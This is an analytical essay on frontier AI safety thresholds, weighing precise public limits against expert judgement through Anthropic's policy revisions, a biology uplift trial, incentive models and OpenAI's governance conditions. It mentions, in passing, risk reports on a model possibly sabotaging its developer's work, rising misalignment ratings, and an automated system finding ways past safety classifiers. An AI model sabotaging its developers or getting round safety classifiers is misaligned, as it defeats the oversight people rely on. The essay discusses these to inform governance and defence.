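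Judging by METR's original reasons and Anthropic's later account, the designers wanted outside checking alongside pressure on companies and preparation for regulation, but it was not their main purpose. Most of the published texts are too vague to support much outside checking anyway. The law has moved closer to making it the main purpose, since California and the EU both hold companies to thresholds that the companies wrote themselves. Regulators will do much of this checking, using material that the public cannot see.

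The legal use of thresholds can also interfere with their internal use, because lawyers who prefer vague promises will also prefer easy targets, even where harder ones would have led staff to do more work.

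## What a precise threshold leaves out

According to premise 3, the credibility a company gains from a precise threshold is worth more than the evidence the threshold leaves out. Losing that evidence is one of four drawbacks. A threshold can also misclassify models, draw effort away from unmeasured work and, when crossing it is expensive, tempt evaluators to conclude that a model falls below it. Anthropic's policy offers evidence on all four. The company wrote unusually definite rules in 2023, loosened many of them in October 2024 and dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, giving its reasons both times.

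### Harmless models caught, dangerous ones missed

A test score is only a rough guide to danger, so wherever a company sets its limit, some harmless models will score above it and some dangerous ones below. For example, if dangerous models average 70 on the invented company's laboratory test and harmless ones average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, the two groups' scores will overlap.

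| Limit | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 60 | 16% | 16% |
| 65 | 31% | 7% |

Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better test reduces both. A public promise makes switching tests harder, because outsiders may suspect the company of looking for an easier one.

The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that tests fixed in advance "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Under the 2023 policy, a model that reached the threshold for self-replication would have needed stronger safeguards. By October 2024, Anthropic no longer thought models at that level needed them, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts further tests. Companies have an interest in finding their own limits too strict, but Anthropic had chosen this one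 partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, so it is plausible that the level was wrong.

A limit can also apply at the wrong moment. The invented company's rule covers only release, so its staff could spend months using a model that scored 63 without breaking the rule. In California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments, which is when the attack happened. If that is right, even a perfectly measured threshold for release would have missed the danger.

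### Evidence that cannot count

Once a company has fixed a rule, what its staff learn afterwards makes no difference. That includes what the invented company's biologists saw in the model that scored 58. This loss is hard to separate from the benefit, because outsiders cannot check what the biologists saw. If the company let such observations excuse a high score, outsiders could no longer tell whether it was keeping its promise.

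In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to argue, from all the evidence they had, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then one of its thresholds. It acknowledged that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Readers learned more than a test score would have told them, but the results were harder to check because readers had to rely on Anthropic's judgement.

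Staff reports that a low-scoring model is dangerous deserve less suspicion than reports that a high-scoring model is harmless. The company has to give up a release to act on a warning, so it has little reason to invent one, whereas a report of harmlessness suits it. The invented company could reduce the loss by letting private evidence block a release but never justify one. It would still hold back a model that scored 63, and could release one that scored 58 only if the biologists had no other serious concern. This rule would not help with harmless models that score too high.

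### Effort goes to what is measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this loss in 1991. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The employer may then do better by paying a flat wage, even though it can measure part of the job.

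A testing schedule creates the same problem. Suppose a full round of tests takes a team nine weeks. If the company promises a round every three months, the team has about eight weeks left in each half-year to improve the tests. If it promises a round every six months, the team has about 17. Outsiders can count the rounds much more easily than they can judge how good the tests are.

In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, partly because it had found that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. It also disclosed a three-day overrun that year, which it said had produced better tests because staff used the time to get more out of the model. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of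 several attempts. Without these techniques, a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic did not say that the schedule caused these omissions, but an observer who checked only the dates would have objected to the overrun and missed the omissions, which were more serious.

Holden Karnofsky raised the worry that staff who think a required safeguard is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose interest in its purpose.

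### Pressure to find that a model falls short

The other losses would arise even if crossing a threshold cost a company nothing. The last depends on the price. Suppose managers have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the evidence gives them a probability *r* that it has. If they wrongly say no, they lose *M* through the harm that follows. If they wrongly say yes, they lose *K* on safeguards or a delay that they didn't need. They expect to lose *rM* by saying no and (1 − *r*)*K* by saying yes, so they will say yes only if:

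*r* ≥ *K* / (*K* + *M*)

If a false alarm and a miss would be equally bad, managers declare the threshold crossed once they think this is at least 50 percent likely. If a false alarm would mean a long pause and be four times as bad as a miss, they wait until they are 80 percent sure. So a model they consider 70 percent likely to have crossed the threshold counts as over it in the first case and under it in the second, on the same evidence. Motivated reasoning can make this worse by lowering their estimate of *r*.

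Karnofsky described such pressure at Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached either of two higher thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for automated research, would have required protection against government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have that protection ready except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models heavily enough to have a similar effect. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the systems lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable call.

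This testimony comes from someone who wanted the policy changed, but it was awkward for an insider to admit, and the incentive would exist at any company. It is a better argument against attaching expensive consequences to thresholds than against making thresholds precise. The old threshold for automated research referred to "dramatic acceleration", and managers could easily convince themselves that this hadn't happened. They can't argue away a score of 63 against a published limit of 60, although they could still have chosen an easy test or made little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Having an outside evaluator run the test would reduce that risk.

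Karnofsky expected that staff would find it easier to be honest about risk once a high assessment no longer triggered unreasonable consequences. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met. This fits the prediction, but other factors may also have prompted the declaration. METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, and Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it legal reasons to disclose.

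### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI in a personal capacity, compared the two versions in detail.

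| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready | Pause training or deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, with new wording |
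| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | Regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic also kept an executive in charge of the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures. It added a category for models that could sabotage the company's work, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's categories without explaining why.

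The old promise to pause had never been unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. If another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, the starting point is reversed. Anthropic begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them in certain situations:

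- If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay as needed to match them.
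- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply. If a comparison with its rivals' risks plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

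Little of what Anthropic removed in February 2026 was precise. It had left its higher safety levels largely undefined and had already dropped several exact requirements in 2024, including a sixfold safety buffer and a rule to use 1 percent of a model's computing power to bring out its abilities. The 2026 revision mainly removed the commitment to pause. It is therefore stronger evidence about the drawbacks of a pause commitment than about those of precise wording.

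Version 3.0 does move further from rules in one respect. Anthropic now considers lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models are safe. It admits that developers may disagree about what a good argument is, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide.

One of Karnofsky's own examples shows a drawback this kind of flexibility can have. Anthropic's staff disagreed over which insiders the "ASL-3" security standard covered. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which left it unclear whether the standard covered other insiders. That month, Anthropic put the standard into effect and excluded all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threats in question didn't require protection against them. This may be right, but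 staff who had been preparing for the standard would have benefited from knowing about the exclusion earlier.

### Risk that is neither provably low nor provably high

Anthropic activated its stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make biological weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky reported that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite investing in a randomised trial. Karnofsky called this uncertain range a "grey zone", and Anthropic called it a "zone of ambiguity".

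Neither named the trial. It was probably the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund and which came out six days before the announcement. But Karnofsky described the results as forthcoming, so he may have meant another trial.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it.

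The researchers had chosen that result in advance as the main one, and on its own it suggests that AI made no difference. Their other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

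Suppose a company had set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success. The interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, so the trial could not show whether the models were above or below the threshold. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a 90 percent chance would have required nearly 900 participants.

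Computer-based tests gave very different results. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, with accuracy rising from roughly 5 percent to more than 17 percent. A model could therefore have crossed a threshold based on such tests without crossing one based on laboratory work, and a company that wanted a precise threshold would have had to choose between them before it knew which tracked the danger better.

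Better evidence also arrives late. The trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, after the companies had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate. They also tested only novices, and people who already know some biology may get more from a model because they can recognise its mistakes.

If Anthropic paused in the grey zone, where it could not show others that the danger was real, Karnofsky expected people to think it was crying wolf, and competitors to find it easier to raise money and recruit. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for their warnings to persuade governments.

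The zone may be narrower than this suggests. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion project in which forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved notably closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Forecasters can reach agreement more easily than governments and rival companies can, but this convergence shows that even an ambiguous trial can reduce disagreement.

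Vaguer wording would not solve this problem, since a company that had promised only to keep risk "acceptable" would have faced the same conflicting evidence with even less guidance about what to do. Anthropic's response in May 2025 shows that a company can act while the evidence is unclear if the burden is manageable, and Anthropic reported that the burden on its operations was reasonable. Acting under the same doubt is much harder when the required response is to stop developing models.

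### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund at GovAI worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They doubted that a risk report that called the danger unacceptable but still justified deployment would provoke the same reaction. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, this means Anthropic had reduced *L*, its loss from going ahead.

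They nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and relied on the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. Anthropic believed that pausing would make it fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Relying on the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even if it wasn't. They preferred the honest course of dropping the commitment and explaining why, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability.

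Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the commitment later, but he objected that people had relied on the commitment. Oliver Habryka, a critic he quotes, recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted that many employees had made the commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be, and that the policy had played some part in recruiting people concerned about safety. Thomas also said the early versions contained "huge decision-critical ambiguities", so even the best-known pause commitment was less precise than it looked.

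Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its word. The two views are consistent. Outsiders can seldom judge a company's reasons for dropping a promise, so they learn little from the promise if the company can drop it without penalty whenever it has good reasons. Mowshowitz pointed out that public anger had always been the enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated any loosening as dishonourable, and wanted them to ask whether each change was good on its merits. He also denied that Anthropic could revise its policy at will, noting that the rewrite had taken about a year.

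The anger hurt the company whose promise had been clearest. One reader complained to Mowshowitz that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for making light of safety. If so, other companies may conclude that they should never promise so much.

Critics also object that a company with the discretion to do the right thing can also choose to do nothing. Karnofsky concedes this. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish risk reports and goals, but nothing in the text ensures that either is good. He expects outsiders to compare what companies publish and put pressure on those that do poorly. Williams and Freund were less confident, because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Mowshowitz doubted that the fear of missing a goal would motivate the company as much as the threat of having to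 stop. Chris Painter of METR worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever triggering an alarm.

### Keeping the letter of an agreement

A company can also keep a precise promise and still leave its critics dissatisfied. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for leaving its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company. One condition concerned directors who sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and therefore owe nothing to the company's investors.

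A year later, in *OpenAI Report Card*, critics judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit had appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board but not the company's. Two of its 11 directors then served only the nonprofit, and the other nine sat on both boards.

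The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) complicates both halves of that verdict. It requires that within a year "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the chair of the safety committee, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. OpenAI missed even the letter of the condition if "current" refers to the signing date, but complied if it refers to the deadline. Delaware's condition, as reported in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, avoids this ambiguity by requiring at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. OpenAI clearly met that condition.

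The California agreement's intent is harder to establish. It requires annual training for people who serve on both boards, so the attorney general evidently expected many directors to do so. The critics' real complaint is that the required number was too low, which is a criticism of the agreement more than of OpenAI's compliance. They were also wrong to write that the agreement obliges the nonprofit to staff and resource its safety committee properly. The closest provision requires the company to supply staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests.

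The number of directors is weak evidence of how well they oversee the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, saw early signs that the nonprofit was exercising less oversight than the agreements were designed to ensure, and noted that much of the relevant information was not public. The California agreement lets the safety committee halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it, so the committee can act on evidence the thresholds don't cover. But the agreement does not require OpenAI to tell the public when the committee does so.

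## When the gain in credibility exceeds the loss

Premise 3 compares the credibility a company gains from a precise threshold with the evidence the threshold leaves out. Nobody has measured either, but a calculation with invented numbers can show what the comparison depends on.

### A worked trade-off

Suppose a company develops 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. If its experts judge each model honestly, using everything they know, the company releases two dangerous models and holds back two harmless ones. If it instead follows a threshold that outsiders can check, it ignores much of what its experts know, and so releases five dangerous models and holds back seven harmless ones. Releasing a dangerous model does 5 units of harm, and needlessly delaying a harmless one does 1.

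The threshold's mistakes cost 5 × 5 + 7 × 1 = 32, while those of honest judgement cost only 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12. If the experts always had the last word, the company would do better without the threshold. But managers under commercial pressure may overrule them. The experts correctly hold back 18 dangerous models, and if managers release a share *x* of these anyway, they add 18 × 5 × *x*, or 90*x*, to the cost. The threshold is then the better choice when:

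12 + 90*x* > 32

This is true once *x* exceeds 20/90, or about 22 percent. If managers overruled the experts on four of the 18 models, the two methods would lead to equal losses.

A company can also break its threshold. If it releases 10 percent of the 15 dangerous models that the threshold catches, the threshold's loss rises by 7.5 and the break-even share rises to about 31 percent. More generally, if it releases a share *y* of those 15, the threshold does better only when *x* is greater than about 0.22 + 0.83*y*. So a company that breaks its threshold as often as it overrules its experts can never gain from having one, because the threshold leads to more mistakes than the experts' judgment and restrains the company no more.

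Premise 3 therefore depends on a precise promise being much harder to break than a vague one. Outside checking is supposed to create that difference by making (*p* − *q*)*L* larger than *b*. If nobody can see the scores and the board doesn't enforce the limit, *y* may be close to *x*, and the company would do better to rely on judgement.

The other numbers matter to different degrees. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

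| Change | Cost of the threshold | Cost of judgement | Break-even *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 12 + 90*x* | 22% |
| The company breaks the threshold in 10% of the cases it catches | 39.5 | 12 + 90*x* | 31% |
| A dangerous release costs 100 instead of 5 | 507 | 202 + 1,800*x* | 17% |
| The threshold misses 10 dangerous models instead of 5 | 57 | 12 + 90*x* | 50% |
| Only 5 of the 100 models are dangerous, with the same error rates | 14.6 | 4.9 + 22.5*x* | 43% |

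However much harm a catastrophe would do, the break-even share never drops below one in six, because the threshold lets through three more of the dangerous models than honest judgement does. The quality of the test matters much more. A threshold that misses half the dangerous models is worth having only if managers overrule their experts at least half the time. When dangerous models are rare, a threshold can seldom help but has many chances to delay a release needlessly.

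This calculation counts only the company's own releases. A rival that believes the promise might also hold back a model. If that were worth 10 over the same 100 models, the break-even share would fall from 22 to 11 percent. But if the threshold is too lenient and legislators trust it, they might decide they needn't act, which would raise the break-even share.

### Which of these numbers anyone can estimate

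A company can estimate the cost of a delay because it knows roughly how much it expected to sell. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a catastrophe, but the comparison doesn't depend much on that estimate.

The share of dangerous models and both sets of error rates are harder to estimate, because someone would have to find out which models really were dangerous. Even the eight-week laboratory trial with novices didn't settle this for biological risk. Researchers can compare a cheap test with a more realistic one to estimate roughly how often the cheap test gives misleading results, but even the realistic test is only a stand-in for an attack.

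An evaluator with inside access could help estimate *x* by recording every time experts recommended a delay and what managers then did. But the record would be short. If managers had overruled one of five recommendations, the observed rate would be 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from below 1 to about 72 percent. The record also would not show whether the experts had been right.

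On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy no longer contained a general promise to pause. In April, the company had only clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit. So a company that relies on judgement can hold back even within weeks of filing to sell shares, which is some evidence that *x* at Anthropic is below 100 percent. But a company that released a model over its experts' objections would be unlikely to announce it, so outsiders can't tell from announced pauses how often managers give in.

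Amodei's account has the same limitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe, a promise whose only threshold is the company's own belief.

The easiest number to estimate is *y*, at least for companies that publish both their limits and their scores, because anyone can count the breaches. When companies keep their scores private, *y* is as hard to estimate as *x*.

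### Freedom up to a cap

Economists have studied a similar choice in more general terms, asking how much freedom to give someone who knows more than the public but is tempted to misuse that knowledge. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005), by Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, considers a central bank that has private information about the best inflation rate but is tempted to surprise people with higher inflation. Under the paper's assumptions, the best rule is a simple cap on inflation, below which the bank may choose any rate. More elaborate rules, such as one that gives the bank less freedom after a year of high inflation, do no better.

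The cap tightens as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the private information. If the temptation is severe and the information matters little, the bank should have no discretion at all.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the best inflation rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4 percent, and only the bank knows it. Because of the temptation, the bank always aims one point too high. The table gives the average squared error of three policies, both in this case and when the bank aims two points too high.

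| Policy | Bank aims 1 point too high | Bank aims 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| The bank chooses freely | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| The bank must always choose 2% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Best cap | 0.67 (cap of 3%) | 1.33 (cap of 2%) |

With the smaller temptation, a cap of 3 percent beats both complete freedom and a fixed rate. The best cap is 2 percent when the temptation is larger. The bank always wants at least that much, so it always chooses 2 percent and never uses its information.

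An AI company is likewise more tempted to release too early than too late. A cap on risk would let it be as cautious as it liked, but no private evidence could justify exceeding the cap. One such cap would be a rule that private evidence can block a release but never justify one.

The model fits AI companies badly in other ways. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe assumed that the public observes inflation, but the public cannot observe the risk from an AI model, only a test score. They also assumed that what the bank learns each period is unrelated to what it learned before. An AI company's knowledge of one AI model carries over to the next, so a simple cap may not be the best rule. Finally, society sets the bank's cap and can commit to it, but an AI company sets its own cap and can raise it.

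Legislators could set the cap instead. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors. If the law fixed such a limit, companies would choose their own pace below it. Regulators would still need to measure that pace, which METR could do only within a wide margin even with inside access.

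### Exceptions after an audit

A cap also holds back models that score too high for innocent reasons, such as leaked questions. Marina Halac and Pierre Yared studied a remedy in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020). In their model, a rule-maker faces a better-informed person who always wants to go further than is desirable. The rule-maker can pay for an audit that reveals what this person knows.

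If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The person may act freely up to the limit or request an audit. If the audit shows a strong enough case for exceeding the limit, they may take the action that the facts justify. If audits cost more, the rule-maker may prefer to audit only intermediate cases, but that rule sometimes requires insisting on a result that both sides know is bad. If the rule-maker would give in then, the limit with an escape clause is still best.

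In the worked trade-off, suppose an audit costs 0.2 and is always accurate. A company that knows which of its models are harmless would request audits only for the seven that the threshold wrongly caught, and would then release them all. The total cost would fall from 32 to 26.4 (25 for the missed models and 1.4 for the audits), and the break-even share would fall from 22 to 16 percent.

The argument is weak where it assumes that audits reveal the truth. METR reported in November that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. A company also has more reason to request audits if auditors make mistakes, since they might clear a dangerous model. If the company requested audits for all 22 models above the threshold, and the auditors cleared the seven harmless ones but also two of the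 15 dangerous ones, the cost would be 39.4, which is worse than allowing no exceptions.

Halac and Yared also assumed that the rule-maker controls the audit. If an AI company chose its own auditor or could overrule the result, its escape clause would lack the safeguard that makes it work.

### Measured and judged promises together

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), asked when an employer should combine measurement with judgement. A firm can see how much a worker contributes but cannot prove it in court. It can promise a bonus based on its own assessment, but it will pay only if its reputation is worth more than the money it would save by cheating. It can also promise to pay for something measurable, such as the number of sales. A court can enforce that promise, but it may encourage the wrong behaviour.

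Research on incentive contracts has found that measurable targets and the firm's own judgement can support each other. Sometimes a contract based on either one alone isn't worthwhile but a combination is, because the measurable part reduces how much the firm has to promise on trust. An AI company is in a similar position, since it assesses its own models and loses out if the verdict is unfavourable. A pause is a lot to promise on trust, but if an exact threshold covered the clearest cases, the company would have to resist the temptation to judge in its own favour only in the rest.

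But good measurement can also destroy trust. Suppose the firm has promised a bonus of $10,000, and its future dealings with the worker are worth $12,000 if the worker trusts it and nothing otherwise. It will pay, because cheating would cost it $12,000. If a better measure of sales let the firm earn $4,000 even from a worker who no longer trusted it, cheating would cost only $8,000, which is less than the bonus, so the firm would not pay. Likewise, if outsiders would keep relying on a company's published thresholds after they stopped believing its risk assessments, the company would lose less by making those assessments dishonestly.

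In this model the worker also knows what the work was worth, and so knows when the firm has cheated. The public seldom knows whether a company was right to call an AI model safe. Employees and embedded evaluators are closer to the worker's position, but the company needs the trust of many people who know less.

### Exact procedures around judged content

In these models, the best approach is usually to fix part of the decision and leave the rest to judgement, unless temptation is severe and private information matters little. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, similarly combines the two, committing the company to exact procedures while leaving most conclusions about risk to its staff.

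| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | The date and the topics covered | Whether the risk really is "low" |
| Get an outside review of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model | Whether a review appeared, and who wrote it | Whether the model and the redactions meet these descriptions |
| Follow the safeguards described in a report, or report noteworthy departures | Whether later reports list any departures | Which departures are noteworthy |
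| Publish every change to the policy by the day it takes effect | The old and new texts | Whether the change is a good one |

#### A sharp trigger for review

Managers have less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers a review rather than a pause, because a review is much less disruptive. If an unnecessary review were a ninth as bad as a missed danger, they would call for one once they thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model had crossed the threshold. In the earlier example, where a false alarm meant a long pause, they waited until they thought the chance was 80 percent.

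A trigger that leads only to a review can also be more sensitive. Suppose the company in the worked trade-off lowers its limit until it catches 40 models, including 19 of the 20 dangerous ones. Outside reviewers with access to the private evidence then examine all 40, and each review adds 0.2 to the loss. They clear two dangerous models and hold back two harmless ones. The total loss is 25, compared with 32 under the strict threshold. It consists of 15 for the three dangerous models released (one missed and two cleared), 2 for the needless delays and 8 for the reviews.

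This works only if the company usually accepts the reviewers' verdict. If it overrules them on more than about 8 percent of the 17 models they correctly hold back, the strict threshold is better. That is a demanding condition, but the company can overrule its own experts privately, while it has to overrule a published verdict in public.

Anthropic's trigger is less precise than this. The company must complete an outside review if a risk report both covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions go that far. Williams and Freund, commenting for GovAI, considered these conditions narrow.

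Anthropic's November declaration doesn't settle whether the next report must go to a reviewer, because that requirement depends on the models the report covers, and the declaration was based on expected future models.

The Trust can request a review at any time. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report, and thought it should at least do so for the next one. METR reviewed two parts of that report anyway, so Anthropic has gone beyond its minimum.

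Once a review is compulsory, the rules for it are fairly exact. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days. They see almost all of the report, and must say whether the redactions are justified and whether any redaction matters to a disagreement. But the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy will already have approved the report, so a critical review may appear after the company has acted. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board considers a report, and may later require this.

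#### Reports at fixed intervals

A fixed interval makes a company publish an assessment even when it would prefer to wait. In each report, Anthropic must cover every publicly deployed model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The information can't be more than 30 days out of date when published. If the company determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis.

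The second report appeared on 14 August 2026, within six months of the first, so the next is due by mid-February. Readers couldn't verify most of its 186 pages, but they could compare it with the first report. A cybersecurity blogger did this the next day, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and noticed that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research was still "low", but the company sounded less sure of it because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

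Neither "low" nor "very low" has a precise meaning. But if the company uses the words consistently and changes its description of the risk from "very low" to "low", outsiders can tell that it thinks the risk has grown.

#### A duty to explain departures

If a company has to follow every safeguard it describes, it has a reason to describe very few. Anthropic lets itself depart from its descriptions if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, usually in the next risk report. It also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

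In August, this kind of reporting revealed a serious failure. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which it had not noticed before, and revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons. No outsider could have caught the problem by reading the policy, and a company required to explain itself still can't report something it hasn't discovered. But the disclosure gave readers a reason to ask how closely Anthropic monitors its safeguards.

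Outsiders can't tell whether a report that lists no departures reflects good conduct, poor monitoring or a narrow definition of "noteworthy". Employees and embedded evaluators are better placed to tell. Unredacted reports go to at least 200 staff, some of whom should recognise an omission in their own field.

#### A public record of changes

That figure of 200 is recent. Until July, the unredacted reports went to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that as the company grew, some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The change log shows that "at least 200" replaced a broader promise, but someone who saw only the new text might take it for a firm new safeguard.

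Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after version 3.0 and published the new text with a summary of the changes each time. It must do this on or before the day a change takes effect, whereas California's SB 53 gives developers 30 days. Critics can therefore object by the time a change takes effect, rather than after the company has acted on it for weeks.

Anthropic (2026) also listed twelve updates to the public safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, dated between April and October. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase of two ambitious security projects was due, it moved the deadline to 30 September to spend the resources on more general security improvements. On 19 October it announced that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the first project. It added that it had concentrated on testing how much the new measures would slow its work, not on the physical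 security that should go with them.

Readers can see from this that the company moved a deadline shortly before it arrived, and that it left out part of the work. They can't judge whether "broadly achieved" is fair, or whether the other improvements were worth the delay.

A record is more useful if it preserves the original wording. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the text of former goals. One goal, from February, was to find ways past Anthropic's classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of people who compete for its rewards. Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, usually within two days. Because the original text is still there, readers can see that the goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, while the comparisons used only those for biological weapons.

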